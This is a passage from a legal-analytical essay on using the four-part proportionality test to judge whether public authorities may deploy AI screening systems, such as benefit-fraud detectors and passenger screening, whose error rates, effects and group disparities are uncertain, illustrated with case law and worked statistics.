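# Using the proportionality test to decide whether to deploy an AI system of uncertain reliability

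## The proportionality test and what can be unknown about an AI system

Courts in many countries use the proportionality test, a set of four questions, to decide whether a public authority was justified in limiting a protected right. They ask whether the authority had a legitimate aim, whether the measure serves that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would serve it equally well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden on the people affected. Lawyers call any limitation of a protected right an interference, whether or not it is justified. A police force that scans faces in a shopping street may interfere with the right to private life, and so may a welfare office that scores claimants for risk of fraud. Both are deployers, which means they use an AI system, usually one that another organisation has built.

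Every question in the test after the first depends on facts about the system that deployers often lack. A police force may know how a face-matching product scored in its maker's laboratory, but not how it performs on a wet evening outside a football ground, or whether officers would have made the same arrests without it.

### Where the test comes from

Nineteenth-century Prussian judges used early elements of the proportionality test to restrain the police. Jackson (2015), in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, describes the structured doctrine that courts in Germany, Canada and Israel developed after the Second World War. The Canadian version comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986), which concerned a narcotics statute that treated anyone possessing a drug as a trafficker unless he proved otherwise. The judges accepted that curbing the drug trade was important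 enough to override the presumption of innocence, but they struck the provision down because it was irrational to infer from a small amount of a drug that its owner meant to sell it. Roughly like a risk-scoring system, the provision turned an observed fact about a person into a conclusion about that person. It is uncertain whether the Canadian judges had German law in mind; Jackson lists European human rights cases and a 1980 American decision as other possible models.

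British judges adopted the Canadian test, at first with only three parts, leaving out the final weighing of benefit against harm. Lord Reed set out all four parts in the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), a challenge to a Treasury direction that cut an Iranian bank off from the UK's financial markets over its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), the whole court approved his wording but split over how to apply it, and the majority struck the direction down. European Union judges use a more compressed formula, while the European Court of Human Rights takes a looser approach and leaves national authorities some latitude. Many writers count three steps because they fold the legitimate aim into suitability, but Borowski, in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*,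 points out that the requirements are the same either way.

### The four questions and the one before them

In Lord Reed's order, a court asks:

1. Is the aim legitimate, and important enough to justify limiting a protected right? If not, the authority may not pursue it at the expense of that right with any tool, however accurate.
2. Does the measure contribute to the aim (suitability, or rational connection)? If not, people bear an interference that achieves nothing. The aim is still a good one, and the authority may look for another tool.
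3. Would a less intrusive measure serve the aim equally well (necessity, or minimal impairment)? If so, the authority must use that one instead.
4. Do the effects on people's rights outweigh the likely benefit (balancing, or proportionality in the narrow sense)? If so, the authority has to forgo the benefit, even though the measure works and nothing milder works as well.

A measure that fails one question fails the test, and the court can stop there. Jackson explains that judges therefore reach balancing only where the government's interest and the right genuinely conflict. The order of the questions matters when evidence is short, because a court that finds a screening tool useless doesn't need to find out how intrusive it is. Few measures fail on the last question alone. *Section 1*, the Department of Justice Canada's guide to the Canadian test, lists only one case in which the country's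 Supreme Court passed a measure on the first three questions and failed it on the fourth.

A court first applies the legality test, which asks whether clear, public rules limit the use of the power. In Canada the limit on a right must appear in a statute, a regulation, the common law or a binding policy that is precise and accessible enough for people to regulate their conduct by it. Internal guidelines for officials do not qualify. Jackson notes that Canadian customs officers who singled out gay and lesbian material lost on this ground because their discrimination rested on internal administrative decisions. A deployer with excellent rules can pass this test even if its system does not work, but good performance cannot make up for missing rules. If no public rule limits whose face a police force may put on a watchlist, even a flawless matching system fails the test. The English Court of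 Appeal faulted South Wales Police on this point in *Bridges*, the 2020 facial recognition case.

### Error rates

Suppose a welfare office runs 100,000 claims through a fraud detector, and 1,000 of the claims are fraudulent, a base rate of 1%. The detector flags 900 of the fraudulent claims, so its sensitivity, the share of fraudulent claims it flags, is 90%. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claims, so its false positive rate, the share of honest claims it flags, is 5%. Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged claims are fraudulent, so its precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is about 15%.

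The four quantities are connected:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

With the same detector and the same number of claims, precision moves a great deal as fraud becomes rarer.

| Base rate | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
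| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

Even if a vendor truthfully reports its detector's sensitivity and false positive rate, the office cannot tell what share of the people it investigates will be innocent until it knows how common fraud is among its own claimants. A single figure for accuracy, the share of outputs that are right, is even less helpful. In the example, a detector that never flagged anyone would classify 99% of the claims correctly but catch no fraud.

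Accuracy also differs from the reliability of a premise, which is how well the evidence supports a factual assumption in the argument. An office may have excellent evidence that its detector is inaccurate, or no evidence about a detector that happens to be accurate. The second case is the difficult one for the proportionality test.

### Four facts that may be missing

The most obvious unknown is the system's error rates in real use. Laboratory figures may not carry over to a place with different lighting, older records or a different population, and the deployer changes the rates whenever it moves the score at which the system raises a flag. Suitability depends on these rates, since a detector that flags at random does nothing to help find fraud. But the standard for suitability can be low. In the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler (Appellant) v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and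 Development Affairs* (2025), a challenge by a British citizen whose assets the government froze after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the majority required only a plausible contribution to the aim. A system with poor precision could meet that standard. Its errors would then matter mainly in balancing, because every false positive subjects a person to the interference without advancing the aim.

A deployer that knows the system's error rates exactly may still not know whether the system improves the outcome the deployer cares about. Investigators may have no time to follow up a correct flag, or may have been about to open the same file anyway. Suitability, necessity and balancing all depend on the system's effect on that outcome. Without knowing that effect, nobody can say whether the system contributes anything, whether an alternative would do as well, or what benefit there is to weigh against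 the harm.

The size of the gap depends on how the deployer states its aim. If a welfare office aims to identify high-risk claims, its detector meets that aim by producing a list. If the office aims to recover money lost to fraud, someone has to measure how much is recovered. The Department of Justice Canada warns that courts distrust very abstract aims and do not accept a mere description of the means as an aim, which rules out the first formulation. None of the four missing facts affects whether an aim is legitimate, but a careful answer to the first question determines what someone must measure to answer the later ones.

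Another possible unknown is intrusiveness, or how serious the interference is for the people affected. It depends on what data the system collects, how long the deployer keeps the data, how many people the system checks and what happens to those it flags. Intrusiveness matters for necessity and balancing, but not for suitability. It matters for necessity because identifying the less intrusive of two measures requires some view of how intrusive each is. It also affects how closely judges examine the decision, since the UK Supreme Court held that the respect due to the government's view depends partly on the degree of interference.

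Finally, the deployer may not know how the errors fall on different groups, because an overall false positive rate can hide the differences. Suppose the 99,000 honest claimants include 82,500 people born in the country and 16,500 born abroad, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of the first group and 20% of the second. That makes 1,650 false flags among those born in the country and 3,300 among those born abroad. The overall rate is still 5%, but people born abroad, who are one sixth of the honest claimants, receive two thirds of the false flags. Balancing depends most on how the errors are distributed because, as the Department of Justice Canada explains, the earlier questions are anchored in the purpose of the measure, and only the last takes full account of how severe the effects are for individuals or groups. Necessity can also depend on it, if a different threshold or a manual check would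 catch as much fraud and spare the smaller group.

### Not yet measured, not measurable, withheld

An evidence gap is a fact that the proportionality test requires but the person applying it does not have. The reason the fact is missing matters legally. According to the Department of Justice Canada, Canadian courts require scientific or social science evidence where it is available. Reason and logic may suffice where the evidence is inconclusive, or where it does not exist and could not have been developed. A deployer that never tested its AI system cannot easily argue that the evidence could not have been developed.

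Most unknown error rates could be measured. The office can estimate its detector's sensitivity, even though it hasn't heard of the frauds the detector missed, by investigating a random sample of the claims that the detector passed. This is possible but expensive, because in the example only 100 frauds are hidden among 94,150 unflagged claims, so a sample of a thousand would turn up about one.

Some facts do turn out to be impossible to measure. Nobody can observe an attack that a would-be terrorist gave up because of airport screening, and no realistic trial would show an effect on very rare events. In the sanctions case, the UK Supreme Court recognised how hard it is for anyone, including ministers and judges, to know what influences President Putin or whether any single sanction has had an effect. Four of the five judges accepted a plausible account of how freezing Mr Shvidler's assets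 might help. Lord Leggatt dissented, finding that the government had shown no rational connection between the freeze and its aim. So even when people agree that a fact cannot be measured, they still have to decide how much reasoning is needed in place of a measurement. One answer is the weight formula of the German legal theorist Robert Alexy, in which a consideration counts for less when the premises behind it are less reliable.

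A withheld fact is one that somebody knows but does not disclose. A vendor may treat its test results as a trade secret, or a fraud office may fear that claimants will learn to evade the detector. More research by outsiders is a poor remedy in these cases. Disclosure helps, and so does a burden of proof, which is the rule for who loses if a fact is not shown. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a fact was withheld or never measured, because a vendor that refuses to publish its figures may give the same reply as one that has none.

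### Reviewing a decision and making one

Courts usually apply the test after the event, when someone affected brings a challenge, while deployers and regulators apply it beforehand. In Borowski's account, parliament balances rights against public goods when it writes a statute, an authority does so again for the case in hand, and then one court after another may review the result. These courts ask whether the decision before them was lawful, rather than making it afresh.

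The majority in the sanctions case made the same distinction. In the passages quoted in Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025), they held that the public authority decides what to do, while the court assesses for itself whether the action is proportionate and hence lawful. Judges do not retake the decision, but they may find a measure disproportionate even where the authority considered everything relevant and reached a rational view.

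Borowski illustrates the difference with a limit on nitrogen oxide from coal-fired power stations. If the burden on the operators and the harm to the environment have exactly equal weight, parliament may impose the limit or not. A constitutional court must accept either choice, because on the usual definition a measure fails only if the harm to rights outweighs the benefit. A welfare office whose considerations are evenly matched is in the same position as parliament. It may lawfully switch the detector on, but that gives it no reason to do so. Even with legal advice that a deployment would survive in court, the office must still decide whether to deploy.

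Missing facts also affect deployers, regulators and judges differently. Before launch, a deployer can wait, run a small trial, press the vendor for figures or buy something else. A regulator can attach conditions, often for many deployers at once, though it has to work without a concrete complaint. A judge must decide the claimant's case on the record, which may be fuller than the one the deployer had. The UK Supreme Court considered evidence filed up to the hearings because ministers had kept the sanctions under constant review. On that approach, if a deployer keeps its system under review, the evidence at trial may include error rates that nobody knew at launch, and these may help either side.

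A deployer still takes a risk by launching first and looking for support later. Borowski thinks the protection of human rights depends first and foremost on the result, so a careless process need not make a sound decision unlawful. But he also thinks a frantic decision by a handful of legislators deserves less deference than the outcome of a thorough debate, meaning that a court should be less ready to accept their judgement in place of its own. By the same reasoning, an office that never asked for its detector's error rates might still win if the detector proves good, but would have little claim to the benefit of the doubt if the error rates stay unknown.

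## Suitability: whether the system works well enough to serve its aim

An AI system is suitable if it contributes something to the deployer's aim, even if it does not achieve that aim or serve it cheaply. The majority in *Shvidler* accepted a plausible contribution as enough.

For a screening system, "some contribution" has a natural minimum: the people it flags should be true cases more often than people picked by lottery. In other words, its precision should exceed the base rate. Writing s for sensitivity, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate, the condition is

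s × b ÷ [s × b + f × (1 − b)] > b

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves s > f, so the system beats a lottery whenever it flags a larger share of the true cases than of everyone else. This condition doesn't depend on the base rate, so a fraud detector can pass however rare fraud is. Judges don't use this formula, but it gives an idea of how little they require when they ask for some contribution to the aim.

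### A benefits office with uncertain error rates

The welfare office in the earlier example knew its detector's error rates, but another benefits office might have only estimates. Suppose it screens 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector's sensitivity is probably 80% but could be between 60% and 90%, and the false positive rate is probably 5% but could be between 2% and 10%. A small test in which the detector flagged 24 of 30 known frauds and 5 of 100 honest claims would give ranges about this wide.

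| Sensitivity and false positive rate | Frauds found | Honest claimants flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates (80%, 5%) | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Worst case (60%, 10%) | 600 | 9,900 | 6% |
| Best case (90%, 2%) | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |

The office cannot tell whether the system will flag 2,000 honest people or 10,000. This uncertainty will matter a great deal in balancing but hardly matters for suitability, because even in the worst case a flagged claim is almost six times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim drawn at random. If the investigators have time for 1,000 files, a random selection would include about 10 frauds, while a selection of flagged files would include about 139, or between 57 and 313 across the ranges.

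The office could check this by investigating, say, 500 flagged claims and 500 claims drawn at random from the whole pool, preferably without telling the investigators which were which, and comparing the number of frauds. On the best estimates, it would find about 70 in the first batch and 5 in the second. The check would take fairly little work because the office would not have to search for the frauds that the detector missed, which is the laborious part of measuring sensitivity.

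The comparison has to fit the aim, though. If the office wants to recover money, it should compare the sums recovered from the two batches as well as the number of frauds, because a detector may be good at finding small frauds but poor at finding large ones.

### What a vendor's accuracy figure leaves out

An office that hasn't run such a comparison will often have only the vendor's figure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin cancer app whose makers claim 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. The benefits office's detector classifies about 95% of the claims correctly, but a detector that never flagged anyone would score higher, so an office that bought on accuracy alone would choose the useless product.

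Other metrics are also incomplete. Precision doesn't include the frauds that the detector missed, and sensitivity doesn't include the honest people it flagged. The F-score combines the two into one number, so a poor score could come from either kind of error. The AUROC, another common metric, is the probability that the detector scores a random fraudulent claim higher than a random honest one. It covers every possible threshold, so it doesn't show how the detector will perform at the one the office sets.

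Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that whoever chooses a metric also decides, knowingly or not, how bad each kind of error is. A developer can make that decision explicit by giving one kind of error more weight, but then has to say how many wrongful flags are as bad as one missed case. For a public authority, this question belongs to the balancing stage of the proportionality test, but the vendor may have already answered it when tuning the product.

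Another problem is that a detector's precision depends on how common fraud is in the test data. Suppose the vendor tested the detector on 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 honest claims, and it flagged 800 of the fraudulent claims and 50 of the honest ones. The vendor truthfully reports a precision of 94%. In the benefits office, where about 1% of claims are fraudulent, the same detector has a precision of 14%, even with the same sensitivity and false positive rate. The office can calculate this figure from those two rates and its own fraud rate, as long as the two rates hold for its own claimants.

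Test results may not carry over to the setting where the system will be used. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, treat this as a question of external validity, which is whether evidence from a test still holds for the people and setting in which the deployer will use the system. They cite research on software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, whose performance varied between hospitals and which could exploit information specific to a hospital. A test on held-out data may not expose such a shortcut. If the developer randomly splits one dataset into training and test sets, both contain the same hospital-specific information, and the system does well on the test by relying on it. They call the related question of whether the evidence supports the claimed relationship even in the setting studied internal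 validity.

A benefits fraud detector could learn to recognise how one branch fills in its forms, rather than fraud itself, if that branch sent in most of the fraud cases. A confidence interval doesn't account for this problem. The 60% to 90% range for sensitivity reflects the uncertainty from testing only 30 frauds, but it is valid only if future frauds resemble those 30.

### When the target stands in for something else

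A fraud detector can also be good at finding something other than fraud. Mukundan and colleagues use the term "construct validity" for whether an output means what the deployer takes it to mean. Their examples include health spending used to measure health need, although people have unequal access to care, and arrest records used to measure dangerousness, although arrests also depend on where the police look and what they record.

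The benefits office has both difficulties. Its records of past fraud cover only the claims that somebody chose to investigate. A detector trained on them may learn whom the investigators used to suspect, and a test against the same records would score it higher for doing so. The records may also count every overpayment as fraud, including honest mistakes. If half of the 1,000 recorded frauds were really mistakes and the detector found both kinds equally often, only 400 of its 5,750 flags would be actual frauds, and its precision would be 7% instead of 14%.

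More records of the same kind would not reveal the split. Mukundan and colleagues show this with a short piece of probability. Let O stand for everything the office has recorded and Z for what it has not, here whether the claimant meant to deceive. Any assumption q(z | o) about how intention relates to the records gives a joint distribution

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

and when one sums over z, every such distribution gives back the same p(o). An assumption that 10% of overpayments are dishonest therefore fits the records exactly as well as an assumption that 90% are. To choose between them, the office needs a different kind of evidence, such as interviews with claimants, or a defensible reason for ruling some assumptions out.

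Whether this makes the detector unsuitable depends on the aim. If the office wants to recover overpaid money, finding an honest mistake is as useful as finding fraud. But if it wants to catch dishonest claimants, half of the detector's apparent successes don't serve that aim, because they are honest mistakes.

Mukundan and colleagues propose that when a benefit depends on an inference about a person, it should count in the proportionality test only as far as evidence supports the inference. They derive this from *Puttaswamy* (2017), in which the Supreme Court of India recognised privacy as a fundamental right and connected it to dignity and autonomy. Their proposal is stricter than what courts usually require under suitability. A deployer would have to explain what each claim it relies on means, what supports it and where it applies. If the evidence fell short, the deployer would have to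 find more, rely on a narrower claim or stop relying on the output.

A tool can help even if nobody knows exactly what it measures. If flagged files yield fourteen times as many overpayments as random ones, the detector helps recover money whether or not it detects dishonesty. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a benefit still counts if someone has demonstrated it independently of the disputed inference. So suitability requires the system to be valid only for the claim the deployer actually makes. The office in the example could use this evidence to justify writing to flagged claimants to ask for missing payslips, but not to justify a letter that calls them suspected fraudsters.

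### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act sets a requirement that looks stricter than suitability. High-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. These systems include AI for listed uses in areas such as policing, education and public services, as well as AI in certain regulated products. Under the Act as adopted, the requirement would apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to the products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

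The Act doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that "accuracy" in Article 15 means the system's ability to perform the task for which its provider designed it, judged in light of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and not the share of correct outputs. EU product law usually leaves the detail to technical standards, but the standard on accuracy was still a draft in January 2026, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to regulate procedure more than set acceptable error rates.

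There is also no obvious benchmark. A provider might compare the system with a human doing the same job, but would have to choose between an average human and the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that the benchmark should depend on the system's role. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while software that supplements visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable at a lower level of performance.

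Article 15 mainly binds providers, who in most cases assess their own compliance. A provider that complies has shown that the system performs its intended task, which may not be the deployer's aim. The accompanying documentation is more useful for the proportionality test, because providers must list and justify their metrics and state the expected accuracy overall and for the relevant groups of people. The benefits office could redo the calculation above before buying a system, using the system's sensitivity and false positive rate for each group and the office's own estimate of how common fraud is.

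### How the EU's highest court has treated error

The Court of Justice of the European Union first examined the automated screening of passengers in Opinion 1/15 (2017), on a planned agreement to send airline booking data to Canada. Canadian authorities were to analyse the data automatically before passengers arrived, using preset models and criteria. The judges assumed that such an analysis would make mistakes, since it relies on unverified data. They asked for models specific and reliable enough to identify people who might reasonably be under suspicion, but did not ask for an error rate. Because of the margin of error, they also required a human to re-examine every positive result before the authorities took any measure against a passenger, according to the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog (2017).

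Three years later, in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same conditions to French legislation on the automated analysis of traffic and location data from phone and internet use. The analysis covers every user of the networks, and the judges considered it a particularly serious interference. They allowed it only for a limited time, in response to a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and subject to review by a court or an independent body with binding powers. They also required regular checks that the models, criteria and databases were reliable and up to date. The Court imposed these requirements to keep the measure within what is strictly necessary, so they belong to its version of the necessity question rather than to suitability.

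The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) in *Ligue des droits humains* gave suitability more attention. A Belgian human rights organisation had brought the case against the Belgian law implementing the EU's 2016 directive on passenger data. Under the directive, airlines send the booking data of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a national passenger information unit. The unit compares the data with databases of wanted people and objects, and may also check it against criteria for spotting people the police do not yet know. The European Commission's (2020) review of the directive gives examples such as a route longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, or luggage that does not fit the length of the stay. Staff then review every match by hand.

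The judges had figures showing that in 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected the matches of at least five out of six people whom the automated screening had identified. The European Data Protection Board (2021), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, had estimated how many people such screening could affect. In 2019 the systems flagged 0.59% of passengers, and the units passed on 0.11% to the police or other authorities. At those rates, the systems would flag about 5.45 million of the 924 million people who took international flights in the EU in 2018. Reviewers would clear 4.4 million of them and pass on about a million. The total is an extrapolation and may include some flights on which nobody collected the data.

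The Court of Justice of the European Union still found the system suitable. The judges held that false positives and possible false negatives could limit its suitability but not remove it, because the screening had already helped to identify passengers who presented a risk. They added that suitability essentially depended on the human review working properly. So they assessed the software and the reviewers together, and the same software without competent reviewers might have failed the suitability test.

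This conclusion is probably right under the low threshold, but the evidence for it was weaker than it looks. The five-in-six figure combines database matches with matches against the criteria. Many false database matches have a simple cause, described by the European Data Protection Board: booking data often lack a date of birth, so staff cannot rule out a match when a passenger shares a wanted person's name. The combined figure therefore doesn't show how well the predictive criteria work, and their suitability is more doubtful than that of the database matching. The remaining sixth were people whom a reviewer thought worth passing on, not necessarily people involved in crime. The judgment also contains no estimate of how many offenders the screening missed.

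The European Commission concluded that the use of passenger data had proven effective, relying largely on reports and examples from the member states. The European Data Protection Board was not persuaded by thirteen case studies whose details had not been released. In at least one of them, border guards would have caught the fugitive, who had a six-year sentence for drug offences, anyway through a routine database check on arrival.

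Examples of this kind can't show that a system does better than random selection. Picking 0.59% of passengers at random would also pick about 0.59% of the offenders among them, and with more than five million people flagged, some would be offenders by chance. The reviewers' decisions are better evidence. Few people would expect one in six ordinary passengers to deserve a closer look from the police, so if the reviewers applied sensible standards, the screening must have picked out such passengers at least somewhat more often than chance would.

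The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with the errors mainly by setting conditions on how the units may use the system. When they set the criteria, they must consider exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, and they must review the criteria regularly to reduce false positives as far as possible. Reviewers need clear and objective standards, and may pass a person on only on reasonable suspicion. If a reviewer disagrees with the software, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer. According to the commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the Court upheld the directive but in this way curtailed almost all of its central tenets.

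### Self-learning systems

The Court of Justice of the European Union read the directive's term "pre-determined" criteria as excluding self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria or their weights, without human intervention or review. The Court was also concerned that if nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer has nothing to check, and the passenger may be unable to challenge the result in court.

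Neither reason concerns accuracy, so a self-learning system would be unlawful under the directive even if it produced far fewer false positives than criteria an official wrote by hand. The judgment leaves some doubt about a model that developers train by machine learning and then freeze. Its criteria no longer change, so they may count as pre-determined, but the concern about unexplained matches could still apply. Vendors' secrecy about their models can also leave matches unexplained, and it raises the separate question of who must produce the evidence.

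### Whether the threshold ever excludes a poor system

A high error rate alone hardly ever makes a system unsuitable. Imagine that the benefits office's detector caught only 6% of frauds while flagging 5% of honest claims. It would find 60 frauds and flag 4,950 honest people, a precision of 1.2%. Flagging the same number of claims at random would find about 50 frauds. Because the detector finds about ten more, a court that asks only for some contribution to the aim would struggle to call it unsuitable. *Ligue des droits humains* doesn't set a stricter limit. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the judges treated false positives as a possible obstacle to proportionality but did not say how many would be too many.

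Systems that rest on a baseless inference are easier to exclude. The Canadian narcotics provision in *Oakes* failed because it rested on such an inference. Legislators can also ban a doubtful inference without waiting for a court to apply the test. As Mukundan and colleagues note, the AI Act refers to the scientific limitations of inferring emotions from biometric data and prohibits the practice in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

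A court could also accept a small contribution to the aim but require good evidence of it. Nobody could measure the effect of the sanction in *Shvidler*, but the benefits office can check 500 flagged files and 500 random ones and compare how many in each group are cases the system is meant to find. If the office offered only a few success stories, it would be relying on the kind of evidence that did not convince the European Data Protection Board.

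A system can also fail at the human review stage. The benefits office would have 5,750 flags to check. If it has enough staff to check only 1,000 and stops payments to the rest without checking them, the reasoning that justified the passenger screening no longer applies, whatever the detector's error rates.

Finally, a system can be suitable for some people and not for others. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 claims come from self-employed people, with the usual 1% of fraud, and the detector flags 30% of both the fraudulent and the honest claims in this group, which is 30 frauds and 2,970 honest claims. For the self-employed, the detector is no better than choosing claims at random, although its overall figures are still 800 frauds and 4,950 honest people. A court that looks only at the overall figures will find the detector suitable and miss that it fails for the self-employed. If the office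 stopped using the detector on that group, its precision would rise from 14% to 28%, and the office could still expect to find 30 frauds among the self-employed by checking 3,000 of them at random.

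## Necessity: comparing the system with less intrusive alternatives

A fraud detector passes the suitability test if it does better than random selection. The necessity test compares it with other ways of detecting fraud. Whoever applies the test lists the alternatives, estimates how well each would serve the aim and how far it would intrude on people's rights, and rejects the system if one of them would do as well with less intrusion. An alternative that intrudes less but also achieves less is not a reason to reject the system at this stage. In that case, they decide at the balancing stage whether the system's extra benefit is worth the extra intrusion.

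Uncertainty about reliability is a bigger problem for the necessity test than for the suitability test, because a serious alternative is likely to perform much closer to the detector than random selection did.

### When nobody can tell which works better

Suppose the office could replace the detector with a published rule, such as checking every claim with a declared rent far above the local average. Claimants could read the rule, see why the office picked them and object if it had been misapplied. Tests on old files suggest that the rule would find 550 of the 1,000 frauds.

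| | Frauds found | Honest claimants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 800 (600–900) | 4,950 (1,980–9,900) |
| Published rule | 550 (400–700) | 4,000 |

The detector passes the necessity test on the best estimates, because it finds 250 more frauds than the rule, so the rule is not equally effective. But the ranges overlap, and the detector might find anywhere from 500 more frauds than the rule to 100 fewer. The office therefore cannot rule out, from these figures alone, that the rule works equally well. It also cannot be sure which of the two flags fewer honest people.

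How serious this is depends on where the ranges come from. If they reflected only chance in two separate small tests, the detector would very probably be the better tool, because the order would be reversed only if chance had raised one result and lowered the other. Neither range allows for the more serious possibility that next year's claims will not resemble the old files. The rule, for example, may stop working once fraudsters have read it.

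Running both tools on the same new claims would help more than testing each one further on its own. Claims that both tools flag, or that neither flags, do not affect the comparison, so the office only needs to investigate samples of the claims on which they disagree. Without such a test, an office choosing between two products has to compare figures that different vendors obtained on different data. This problem is even worse for general-purpose models.

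Even exact figures would not settle how close an alternative's performance must come to the system's. If "equally well" means the alternative must detect at least as many frauds, any system with a slight edge passes, and the necessity test rarely excludes anything. If a small shortfall is acceptable, someone has to decide how large it can be.

The answer also depends on how many flagged claims the office can investigate. If its investigators have time for 1,000 and pick them at random, they will find about 139 frauds with the detector and 121 with the rule. The gap of 250 shrinks to 18 because most of the flagged claims are never investigated. The office would then struggle to argue that the rule is much less effective.

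### Choosing the baseline

The detector's benefit is the difference between outcomes with and without it. Suppose today's caseworkers find 300 frauds a year by experience alone, and twice as many caseworkers would find 500.

| Baseline | Frauds found without the detector | Extra frauds found with it |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 800 |
| Today's caseworkers | 300 | 500 |
| Twice as many caseworkers | 500 | 300 |
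| Published rule | 550 | 250 |

The top row, which a vendor will naturally prefer, is the right comparison only if the office would otherwise check nothing, and that is rarely true.

Current practice is a more realistic baseline, but if the office has understaffed its fraud team for years, almost any software will look necessary. Comparing the detector with a properly staffed team avoids this problem, but that team doesn't exist yet, so its results are a guess, and hiring it would cost money. If saving money is part of the aim, the cheaper tool nearly always wins, but if money doesn't count at all, a claimant can always reply that the office should have hired more people. A sensible compromise is to ask what the office could have achieved by spending the detector's budget, including the cost of checking its flags, on caseworkers.

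Human decision-makers also make errors, and authorities have often not measured how many. An office that tested its detector carefully but never audited its caseworkers would be comparing a known error rate with an unknown one. Supporters and opponents of the detector could then each assume whatever level of caseworker accuracy suited their argument.

In some fields, the law suggests which alternative to compare the system with. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study of UK discrimination and data protection law, treats the judge's unaided decision as the constitutional baseline in criminal justice, so any algorithm has to be justified against it. This baseline doesn't establish whether the judge or the algorithm decides better.

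### Changing the system instead of replacing it

The alternatives also include the same system with different settings. Suppose the office raises the score at which the detector flags a claim, and the detector then flags 650 frauds and 2,000 honest claimants. It misses 150 frauds that it would have flagged before, so the stricter setting would be less effective if the office could open every flagged file. But if the office can open only 1,000 files, it will find about 245 frauds at the stricter setting and 139 at the looser one. The looser setting is then unnecessary for this office, since the stricter one catches more fraud and flags fewer than half as many honest people.

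Another option is to treat the system's uncertain outputs differently from its confident ones. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. Under selective abstention, the software withholds an uncertain prediction and a human decides without it. Under selective friction, the human sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain.

Both need a measure of uncertainty. The study uses Shannon entropy, which for a prediction with two possible outcomes is

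H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to one of the outcomes. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. The deployer picks a threshold and intervenes whenever the entropy reaches it. With a threshold of 0.9, the software would withhold or flag every prediction with a probability between about 32% and 68%.

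The threshold applies to everyone alike, but its effects may not. Models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their training data. If a lender's software abstains on uncertain cases, applicants from those groups will more often go to manual review, wait longer and depend on the habits of an individual loan officer. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The lender's aim of avoiding wrongful refusals is legitimate. Whether abstention is necessary for it is doubtful, Sargeant and colleagues argue, because the lender could recalibrate the model, set separate thresholds for different groups or use warnings. (Separate thresholds carry a legal risk of their own, since treating people differently because of their race, for example, may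 be direct discrimination, for which the Act allows almost no justification.)

They conclude that warnings are legally preferable because everyone goes through the same process and the human loses no information. But they don't claim that warnings lead to better decisions. They work through hypothetical cases on credit and reoffending rather than running an experiment, and they worry most about a case in which the model tentatively favours an applicant but the loan officer, put off by the yellow flag, refuses the loan. They cite research in which most human overrides of algorithmic recommendations were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. If warnings led to such overrides in a real deployment, the lender would have to consider further alternatives, such as training its staff or making them record their reasons for each override.

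The argument is stronger for lending than for sentencing. Withholding a prediction is a loss only if the prediction would have improved the decision, and an uncertain one may not. If the baseline in criminal justice is a judge deciding without the system, withholding uncertain predictions returns those cases to the baseline, and showing them with a warning is the intervention that needs justifying. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a reoffending score at sentencing if it came with five written warnings. Critics doubt that these warnings have much effect, because judges have limited means of evaluating the tool and tend to anchor on a score once they have seen it.

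### Contact tracing by Israel's security service

In March 2020, the Israeli government began using a counter-terrorism tool to trace the contacts of coronavirus patients. The Health Ministry sent each patient's name and phone number to the Israel Security Agency (Shin Bet), which worked out where the patient had been during the previous 14 days and who had been nearby for more than 15 minutes. The ministry then texted those people to tell them to isolate at home.

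The government said that it had looked for alternatives. According to the first judgment, the Supreme Court of Israel's *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (HCJ 2109/20, 2020), it said that interviews had become impractical as cases rose, private companies' products were inadequate, large international companies had not agreed to help, and the police were technically well behind the agency. The judges accepted the tracing as an emergency measure but held that it could not continue without a statute.

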